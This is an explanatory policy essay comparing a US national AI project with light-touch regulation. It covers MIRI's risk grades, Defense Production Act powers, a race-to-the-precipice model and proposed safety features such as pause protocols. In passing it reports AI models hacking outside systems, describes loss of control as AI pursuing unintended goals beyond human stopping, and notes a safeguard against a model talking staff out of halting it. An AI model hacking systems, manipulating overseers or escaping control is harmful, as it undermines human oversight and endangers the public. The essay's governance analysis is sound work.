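# A national AI project or light-touch regulation: comparing safeguards, proliferation and arms-race risk

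## The two options and the risks on which they are compared

A national AI project and light-touch regulation are two ways of organising the development of very powerful artificial intelligence. A national project is a single, centralised development programme under the direct control of a government, in this debate mainly the US government. Under light-touch regulation, companies decide what to build and release, and the government sets few binding rules. The United States at the end of 2026 has something close to light-touch regulation. The proposal to replace it with a national project has had backers in Silicon Valley and on a commission that advises Congress since 2024. Comparisons of the two mostly focus on catastrophic risks: that people lose control of AI, that terrorists get hold of it, that great powers go to war over it, or that someone uses it to seize power permanently.

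### Why a government might treat AI as a security matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts across all cognitive work. Official documents often conflate the two terms. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which describes superintelligence. The Commission still cited this definition in a March 2026 working paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution"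 crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That label covers all AI and is unrelated to the technical meaning of superintelligence.

Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is harder to steal because it comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

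The security argument starts from the fact that models' useful capabilities can also be dangerous. A system that helps design medicines may also help design a biological weapon, and one that finds flaws in software can break into other people's computers. Models have already done the latter. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

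Another risk is theft, because a rival state that obtains the weights of a leading model catches up, at least for the moment, regardless of its own research progress. A committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the subject in June 2026. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, goes further and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders can hardly check this, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a determined intelligence service could get in.

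### The proposal for a national project

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. He says the main claim of his chapter on it, *IV. The Project* in *Situational Awareness*, is descriptive. He predicts that the US government will not leave superintelligence to a start-up and that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028.

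In Aschenbrenner's forecast, models improve each year until scientists and officials agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, changes opinion in Washington. The companies then merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint effort with the government, which he expects to look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and Congress pays for the chips and electricity.

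Besides making the forecast, Situational Awareness argues that the project would be the least bad choice. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company can withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, and that adequate protection would take vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of data centres on a scale only a government can provide. He considers this almost enough to decide the question by itself. He also wants a chain of command. If superintelligence is a military power, he argues, it should answer to institutions tested over centuries, not to a chief executive or a nonprofit board.

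The safety argument depends on a lead, the time between one developer or country reaching a capability and the next reaching it. A developer with a lead could spend part of it solving safety problems. Competing companies can't easily do that, since whoever pauses may lose the lead to a less careful rival. A merged project removes the pressure from domestic rivals. Aschenbrenner also expects that someone will have to stop hostile states and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build weapons, and doubts that anyone but the US government could lead the effort.

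He allows that ordinary regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly. If it develops fast, he argues, officials and researchers would face life-or-death decisions every week based on ambiguous data, and standards and evaluations would come too late. He is not confident that a government project would handle this competently, but he claims that start-ups would do worse.

In November 2024 the USCC adopted the idea and recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations among the 32 in its report, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts orders for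 them ahead of other orders.

Neither measure deals with stolen weights, safety testing or who is in command, the problems that Aschenbrenner thought made the project necessary. Taken literally, the USCC recommendation would give money and priority to companies that might stay in charge of their own work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), by contrast, starts from a single project under direct government control. So people who say they support "a Manhattan Project for AI" may mean rather different things.

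All versions of a national AI project would be large in scale. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that merely consolidating compute under one organisation would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A full national project could accelerate that growth much more, while costing a smaller share of the economy each year than NASA did in the Apollo years. Supporters can read this as a longer lead over China, with more time for caution, but the same acceleration could equally shorten the time before superintelligence arrives.

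### Light-touch regulation as the default

Light-touch regulation was already in place, so nobody had to propose it as they did a national project. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which presented the Commission's recommendation in February 2025, noted that both the Trump administration and Congress meant to beat China while regulating the AI industry very little. The most visible product of that approach so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed. According to Basu, the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*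 (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and described it as only a start.

This falls far short of a national project, and it came only months before the period for which Aschenbrenner had forecast one. The forecast may still come true, and people still disagree about whether it should. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central political control, always with the same argument. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He objects to private power, whereas the Commission worries about losing to China.

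### MIRI's comparison

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risk of extinction from AI, has a Technical Governance Team that set the two options side by side in May 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and at some point use them, perhaps for decades.
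- **US National Project:** the US government takes increasing control of domestic development, keeps powerful AI away from rivals and terrorists, and races to superintelligence in order to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies go on developing AI with minimal government intervention, possibly with some security requirements.
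- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher grade each scenario on four risks. Loss of control, which they think would probably lead to human extinction, means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, in ways people can no longer stop. Misuse means catastrophic harm caused by malicious or careless people, for instance with an AI-designed biological weapon. War means conflict between great powers over AI. Lock-in means a harmful political order or set of values becoming permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

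| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher say a national project would make it possible to put safeguards in place centrally and would limit proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors by theft, release, copying or independent development. They list an arms race and the breaking of international norms as its drawbacks. They say light-touch regulation would bring fast economic benefits, provoke other countries less and be easy to implement, since it is the default. However, they call it untenable and list its drawbacks as proliferation, the small number of controls available, and racing between companies, which means developing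 faster and with less care because a competitor might get there first.

The project is safer only on misuse, light-touch regulation is safer on war and lock-in, and the two tie on loss of control. Adding up the grades doesn't help much, because the result depends on the number assigned to each grade. For illustration, if all four risks have equal weight and low counts as 1, mid as 2 and high as 3, both options score 10. If high counts as 4, because a high risk is much worse than a middling one, the project scores 13 and light-touch regulation 12, so light-touch regulation is safer. If mid also counts as 3, light-touch regulation scores 14 and the project, still at 13, is safer. With equal weights, the answer depends entirely on whether mid is closer to low or to high, and three-step grades don't measure those distances. With evenly spaced grades, the project is safer exactly when misuse deserves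 more weight than the average of war and lock-in.

The tie on loss of control matters more than the total of the grades. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon will see little difference between the options, because the other three risks only matter if people stay in control, whereas someone who thinks control is a manageable engineering problem will choose on misuse, war and lock-in. The options may also differ more than the tie suggests, since a risk of 30% and a risk of 80% could both be graded "high". The reasons for the two grades differ too. Companies race each other under light-touch regulation, while the project races other countries and, in this scenario, probably uses AI systems to automate AI research, which leaves very little time to notice that something has gone wrong. The project can put safeguards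 in place centrally but still gets "high", presumably because its leaders might not do so when a rival is close behind.

Barnett and Scher say that their grades come from their own analysis and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios, and they attach no probabilities. The grades therefore depend partly on how each scenario is described. A project that sets out to dominate every other country will score badly on war almost by definition, while a more defensive project might not. The lock-in grades look even less reliable. Light-touch regulation gets the better grade, but Barnett and Scher write in the text that its net effect on the distribution of power is unclear, since AI may produce enormous inequality even with many developers and a private actor could also attempt to seize power.

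The grades rest on three stated assumptions: alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is hard; defensive technology will often fail against AI-enabled weapons, especially biological ones; and China will notice an American project and respond. A reader who rejects the first has reason to lower both options' grades for loss of control. One who rejects the second would grade light-touch regulation less harshly on misuse, and one who rejects the third would find the project's grade for war too harsh.

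Barnett and Scher argue for the halt, and did not draw up the table to help anyone choose between these two options. They call both options reckless and dangerous, along with the threat of sabotage, but admit that a halt is difficult to implement and that the political will for it does not yet exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty that the team has since drafted to bring about a halt. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) still held that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who thinks a halt is out of reach still has to choose between the two options, and the table doesn't settle that choice.

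The next step is to replace the grades with estimates. This starts with defining the options, because a project that aims at world dominance would be graded differently from one that mainly guards model weights. Safeguards come next, because the tie on loss of control depends on them, followed by the spread of dangerous capabilities, the response of rival states and the concentration of power. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, needs a separate check because Aschenbrenner and the Commission both use it as their model. The estimates will be solid enough to combine, and to compare with arrangements that lie between the two options, only after these steps.

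## Defining each option precisely enough to compare

"National project" can mean a guarded government laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced training, or federal money for companies that otherwise operate as before. The usual arguments for a project are arguments for the laboratory, while the USCC's recommendation, taken literally, amounts to little more than the money. Someone who defends the laboratory and someone who attacks subsidies may therefore both be right, so comparing their arguments doesn't show which option is safer. "Light-touch" is equally vague. Barnett and Scher allow for some security requirements under that name, but a company required to be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service is much harder to break into than one that decides for itself how much to spend on security.

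The definitions also shouldn't assume what the comparison is meant to test. If a national project is defined as "secure" and "careful", it will win any comparison on theft and safety, whether or not a real one would be either. Each definition should specify who has authority and who has duties, but leave open how well they would carry them out.

### Five questions that fix an option

Most disagreement about what "national AI project" and "light-touch regulation" mean is resolved by answering five questions about frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time.

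- Who owns them? Owners take the profits and normally choose the board.
- Who directs research? Whoever does so decides what to build next and whether to stop when a test goes badly.
- Who may train large models? A government laboratory is only a single project if nobody else may do comparable work.
- Who provides security? This covers guards, staff vetting and the protection of model weights.
- Who may use the results? The answer could be the armed forces, paying customers or anyone who downloads the model.

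The answer can be the government for some of these questions and a company for others. In 2008, for example, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors still held shares in both. If each question had only two possible answers, government or company, there would already be 32 arrangements, and the purest forms of the two options would be two of them.

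The table gives typical answers for eight arrangements, roughly in order from most to least government control.

| Arrangement | Owner | Directs research | May train large models | Provides security | Decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Government | Government | Government, if a law bars newcomers | Government | Government |
| New government laboratory | Government owns the laboratory, investors own the companies | Government, in its laboratory | Both, unless a law bars the companies | Government, at its own site | Each for its own models |
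| Compulsory contracts | Investors | Government, for the work it orders | Companies, as far as compute is left for them | Companies, on the contract's terms | Government, for what it orders |
| Public-private partnership | Investors, or shared | A joint committee | The partners, and outsiders unless a law bars them | Shared | Partners negotiate |
| Government shareholding | Investors and government | Company boards, perhaps with government seats | Anyone | Companies | Companies, subject to any veto |
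| Defence-style contracting | Investors | Companies, to government specifications | Anyone | Companies, to government standards for that work | Government, for what it buys |
| Company control, required security | Investors | Companies | Anyone who meets the standard | Companies, to a legal standard | Companies |
| Company control, no required security | Investors | Companies | Anyone | Companies, as they see fit | Companies |

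The order is only approximate. Unless a law stops the companies from training, a new government laboratory is a less drastic step than it sounds, because it adds one more competitor to the race. Shareholding could belong almost anywhere in the order. A small stake brings the government little except money, a majority of the votes would let it run the company, and a special "golden share" would let it veto major decisions but not direct the company. Aschenbrenner compares the merged effort he forecasts to defence contracting, but it is closer to a partnership with a monopoly than to the way the Pentagon buys aircraft.

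### Soft nationalisation

Governments can move from one row to another over time. In "soft nationalisation", officials gain control over AI companies one power at a time, as their security worries grow, without buying the companies. These powers can cover management, operations, security and finance, and each can start mildly. An agency might first ask for monitoring data, then station an official inside the company, then demand seats on the board, and in the extreme case merge the research team into a government body. Control over training could grow in the same way, from requiring companies to report large runs, to requiring approval for them, to banning them.

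There are good reasons to believe this forecast. Some frontier developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and their models are integrated with the rest of the business, so a buyout would be very expensive and hard to carry out. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead in AI. If they can get the secrecy or military access they want through a few specific powers, they have little reason to take on the rest of what ownership involves. A sudden crisis could still change this. For example, if the government learned that one firm's method made bioweapons easy to design, it might buy the firm and ban the method everywhere else.

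The term can be stretched to cover ordinary regulation. Inspectors visit food factories and power stations, but nobody calls those industries nationalised. It makes more sense to reserve the term for packages of powers that give officials a regular say in what a company trains or whom it serves. Even this narrower idea matters for the comparison, because the United States could reach something close to a national project through a series of small decisions, without Congress ever debating whether to have one.

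### What the Defense Production Act lets a president do

The quickest legal route to a project is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets a president give orders to companies without a new vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three working parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and serve them before other customers. Title III provides money, such as loans and purchase commitments, to expand production. Title VII allows, among other things, voluntary agreements with industry, which would suit the more or less voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner expects.

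A president who wanted a project would probably begin with Title I orders for chips from a manufacturer, computing time from a cloud company and, more doubtfully, a training run from an AI developer. The president only has to deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and presidents read that phrase broadly. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas capacity was essential to national defence, and in October the Energy Department put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That was Title III money, so it is no precedent for forcing a company to act, but a president who can justify a gas pipeline as national defence will have little trouble justifying AI.

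The next step would be to control chips. Title I also covers allocation, the power to decide where scarce supplies go. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that a government which claimed all the compute suitable for frontier training would in effect ban such training outside its own project. The companies would stay private and no law would forbid them to train a model, but they wouldn't have the chips to do it. This is plausible because a frontier training run needs a huge number of specialised chips at once. Officials would only have to control the largest data centres and the supply of new chips, and could ignore people training small models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) had already examined how the government might acquire AI chips under the Act, though for a public cloud.

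Two findings that the Congressional Research Service lists as conditions for using Title I would matter most at this step. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause hardship. The first finding looks easy to make for advanced chips. The second concerns the government's own needs, so an order to supply the project's data centres would probably be easier to justify than one whose real purpose is to leave competitors without chips.

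The president could not use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to seize a data centre or a company. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government would therefore have to pay for what it ordered, and purchases and subsidies under Title III normally need an act of Congress once they pass $50 million for a given shortage. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, but more than half was for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

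### What is contested, and whether the powers are in force

It is unclear how far Title I of the DPA reaches into an AI company, and a dispute in February 2026 nearly tested the question. Anthropic's military contract prohibited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted all its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to invoke the DPA if it refused, as Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to move away from its models. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. The government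 never issued a DPA order, so no court ruled on what one could require.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued at the time that what the Act allows depends on whether the government demands an existing product or demands that a company retrain a model to behave differently. The Act's wording is ambiguous enough to help both sides. A national project would constantly need the second, more ambitious kind of order, since its purpose is to build models that do not exist yet. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, read the threat against Anthropic as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, and called it probably the most far-reaching AI regulation that a US government had ever attempted.

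The DPA is a useful but incomplete basis for regulation short of a national project. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) counted it among the most promising existing powers, together with export rules and emergency economic powers, but concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has a similar reservation about using the DPA to centralise development. A literal reading seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it could work in practice without the approval of Congress or the courts.

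The Defense Production Act (DPA) powers are in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of them expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, had already extended them from 30 September. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November, according to Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026). A stopgap keeps agencies funded, but it extends the DPA only if Congress includes a provision to do so.

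Past experience suggests that Congress will eventually renew the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, although the powers lapsed for most of a year from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions never expire. For the rest, the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but could arguably keep placing orders under framework contracts that already had priority. So a lapse would stop a president from starting a project this way, but might not stop one already running.

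A longer renewal might come with limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the powers to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the bill would add a public step but do little to stop them. Still, a president who wanted a national project to last would need Congress, because the law is temporary and the powers are disputed.

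### The United States in December 2026

On the scale above, the United States is close to the bottom row. Private investors own the frontier developers, company managers direct the research, and nobody needs a federal licence to train a large model. Companies are mostly responsible for their own security, supplemented by the voluntary White House Accord. The government exerts the most pressure over how models are used. The Pentagon tried to dictate the terms on which it could use Anthropic's models, and punished the company when it refused. That isn't quite light-touch, but the dispute is over a contract and gives officials no say in what Anthropic trains next.

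Ownership may change a little. In June 2026, Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026) reported that US officials were interested in a stake in the industry. In July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and reports that the company had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. Companies would donate the shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass some of the returns from AI to citizens.

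OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented a public stake as the best way to share the gains from AI, which is an argument about money. A government with 5% of the ordinary votes could not choose the board or stop a training run by itself. Unless the shares came with a veto or board seats, the deal would not change the answers to the other four questions. Headlines about "public ownership" are therefore poor evidence that a national project is coming.

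The Genesis Mission is easier to mistake for one. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to run experiments. The work covers fields such as fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors, and the department aims to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a first round of investments worth just over $320 million. That round covers only part of the mission, but it is about a hundredth of what the Pentagon requested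 for the DPA.

The mission's purpose is to use AI in science, and building AGI is not among its tasks. The companies keep their owners, their best models and their right to train competing new ones, and the government decides only what happens on its own platform. In the table, the mission would count as a public-private partnership for scientific research, running alongside an industry under company control. It could matter later because it gives the government experience with large AI systems and working relations with the developers, both of which a real national project would need.

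### Two reference cases

The comparison needs one fully specified version of each option. The versions below are assumptions meant to be close to what supporters of each option have in mind. Both start in January 2027 with the same models, stock of chips, export rules and gap in AI capability between the United States and China.

| | National project | Light-touch regime |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | One | Five |
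| Ownership | Investors keep the companies; the government owns the models that the project trains | Investors own the companies and their models |
| Research direction | A director whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Each company's management |
| Large training runs | Only the project, above a compute threshold in law | Anyone, without a licence |
| Security | The government guards the sites and vets the staff, and must aim to keep out foreign intelligence services | Each company decides, with no binding federal minimum |
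| Use of results | The government decides, and may license weaker versions for sale | Each company decides, and may publish its weights for anyone to download |
| Purpose | AGI before China, with no stated aim of dominating other countries | Whatever each company chooses, including profit |
| Legal basis | A new act of Congress | Existing law and voluntary commitments |

Some of these choices favour one side. Giving the project its own law is generous, because Congress has passed no such law and having one avoids the legal doubts about the DPA. Leaving out the aim of dominance, which Barnett and Scher's project has, is also generous. A project that aims only to be first may still frighten China, but how much then has to be estimated. The light-touch regime has no required security, because that is close to how the United States works now. A supporter who would accept a legal minimum can use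 the row above it in the earlier table and expect less theft.

Five is a rough assumption for how many companies could train a frontier model. The number matters because each company is a possible target for thieves, a competitor to the others and a separate place where someone has to decide whether a model is safe. The project also cannot begin at full strength. If it took a year to merge the research teams and move them to secure sites, for example, the country would spend that year under something like the light-touch regime, with the added disruption of a merger, and rivals would already know that the project was coming.

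Neither case assumes good behaviour. The project's director has the authority to pause but may not use it, and the five companies may not keep their voluntary promises. The two cases also differ on all five questions at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in results. If the project comes out safer on theft, for example, the reason could be the government's guards or simply that there is one developer to protect instead of five. Changing one answer at a time would help separate these causes, for instance by giving the five companies the project's level of security. If most of the project's advantage then disappears, it came from better security, which a country can have without a national project.

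## Judging whether safeguards would be put in place

In this comparison, a safeguard is anything a developer does to make a catastrophe less likely, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, keeping it off the internet during those tests, or stopping a training run. To judge whether a safeguard would be put in place, we need to ask whether anyone can order it, whether the people who can order it want to, and whether anyone would notice if they didn't. Supporters of a national project often point out, correctly, that a government could order safeguards for the whole country at once, but this answers only the first question.

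A national project is clearly better only in its authority to impose safeguards. In the reference case, the director can stop the only large training run in the country, while under light-touch regulation five managements decide separately and nobody can overrule them. Whether the director would be willing to stop it is harder to predict, because the director's job is to reach AGI before China and every pause would slow that down. The project would probably be worse at noticing problems, because customers, competitors and independent testers could not try its best models, and an employee who took a complaint to a newspaper might go to prison for leaking secrets.

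The advantage in authority matters most if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of the five companies has an 80% chance of adopting some safeguard and they decide independently. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so a project whose director had only a 50% chance of adopting it would be safer. Real companies don't decide independently, since they hire from the same small group of researchers, copy each other and face the same public pressure. If all five always made the same choice, the chance that all of them adopt it would be 80%, and the project would be less safe.

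### How a race makes developers less careful

A well-known formal argument that competition erodes care comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, using five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, its skill at building AI, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ.
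- **µ** measures how much skill matters. If it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting corners.
- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability c minus its safety s, and the highest score wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

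Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. The cut also has a cost, because the team's own AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when s = µ/(en), which gives

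probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Extra rivals leave the gain from cutting corners unchanged but shrink the cost, since a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

In two other versions of the model, teams know more. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. Setting µ = 1 in the formulas for all three versions gives the following chances of disaster, which illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

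| Whose capability teams know | Enmity | 1 team | 2 teams | 3 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own | 1 | 0% | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 0% | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 53% | 72% |

A single team has no rival to beat, so it takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that when several teams compete, knowing where they stand makes them less careful. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks with safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

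More teams almost always mean more danger, but the danger can fall with more teams when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.7% for six. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

### From six teams to two

The reference case for light-touch regulation has five American companies. Adding one foreign rival, such as a Chinese developer, makes six teams in the race. A national project would merge the five companies but not the rival, leaving two teams. In the top row of the table, this lowers the risk from 83% to 50%, but going from two teams to one would lower it by more. That would require an agreement with the rival or a lead so long that the rival no longer affects the race.

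The merger could even raise the risk if it made the remaining race more hostile. When no team knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so the benefit of going from six teams to two disappears if enmity triples. For example, six teams with an enmity of 0.3 have a 44% risk of disaster, because most of them could live with another's success, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% risk. The model takes enmity as given, so it can't be used to predict whether a government project would frighten China that much.

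The model may also underestimate how safe the project would be. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This formula matches Aschenbrenner's argument that a longer lead allows more care. But the model draws every team's capability from the same range, however many companies merged to form it. A real project that pooled the companies' chips and researchers might have a longer lead than any of them had alone, and could then be more careful than the table suggests.

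The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are, and that no customer, court or regulator rewards care or punishes carelessness. Teams that underestimated the danger would take more risk than the formula predicts. The model is useful mainly for showing which changes help and how they interact. Its most useful lesson here is that the effect of the number of teams depends on how hostile they are to each other.

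### Seven safety features for a national project

A director whose team is ahead in a two-team race still has a reason to cut corners, so the design of the project matters. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many people she interviewed. Many of the procedures come from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing, but no AI project has tried all seven features together.

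| Feature | What it involves | Does it need leaders who are willing to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities on a schedule, after set increases in compute, and whenever one appears | Only to act on the warning |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and thresholds fixed in advance also require a halt | Not for the first hour, but for a long pause |
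| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal authority approve or refuse each major step | The board must be willing, even if the director isn't |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check procedures, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Only to act on the findings |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals' progress and plan for crises | No, but their estimates affect how costly a pause looks |
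| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Only if it is to lead to a treaty |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI systems may run and speed up AI research | Yes, from the beginning |

The pause protocol depends partly on whether senior people are willing to keep a run halted. An employee who saw something alarming could halt a run through a single designated contact, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it couldn't talk them out of it. Within the hour, the employee would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could misuse this power, which is one reason for requiring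 senior approval after an hour. That requirement also means that a junior employee could halt a run for only an hour without senior support.

For longer pauses, she relies on checkpoints. The engineers would have to present a safety case at four points: before training, after the main phase of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before it gets new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for the use in question. The engineers could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This reduces the need for brave leaders, because the project stops unless the engineers can show that it is safe to go on.

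Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary and that following her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improves. The reference project's purpose is to reach AGI before China, so its leaders would soon have to choose between following the rules and pursuing that goal. A law could strengthen the rules in advance, but a director or president who thought China was about to win would face great pressure to lower the thresholds.

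A board with binding powers is the best protection against this. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints that board's members and the Senate confirms them, with at most five members and no more than three from one party. The Energy Department has to answer the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board the power to refuse, which would make it more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding rules for reactors. The board would add a second group of people who had to be willing to take the risk, but because the president would still choose its members, it would not guarantee that either group was cautious.

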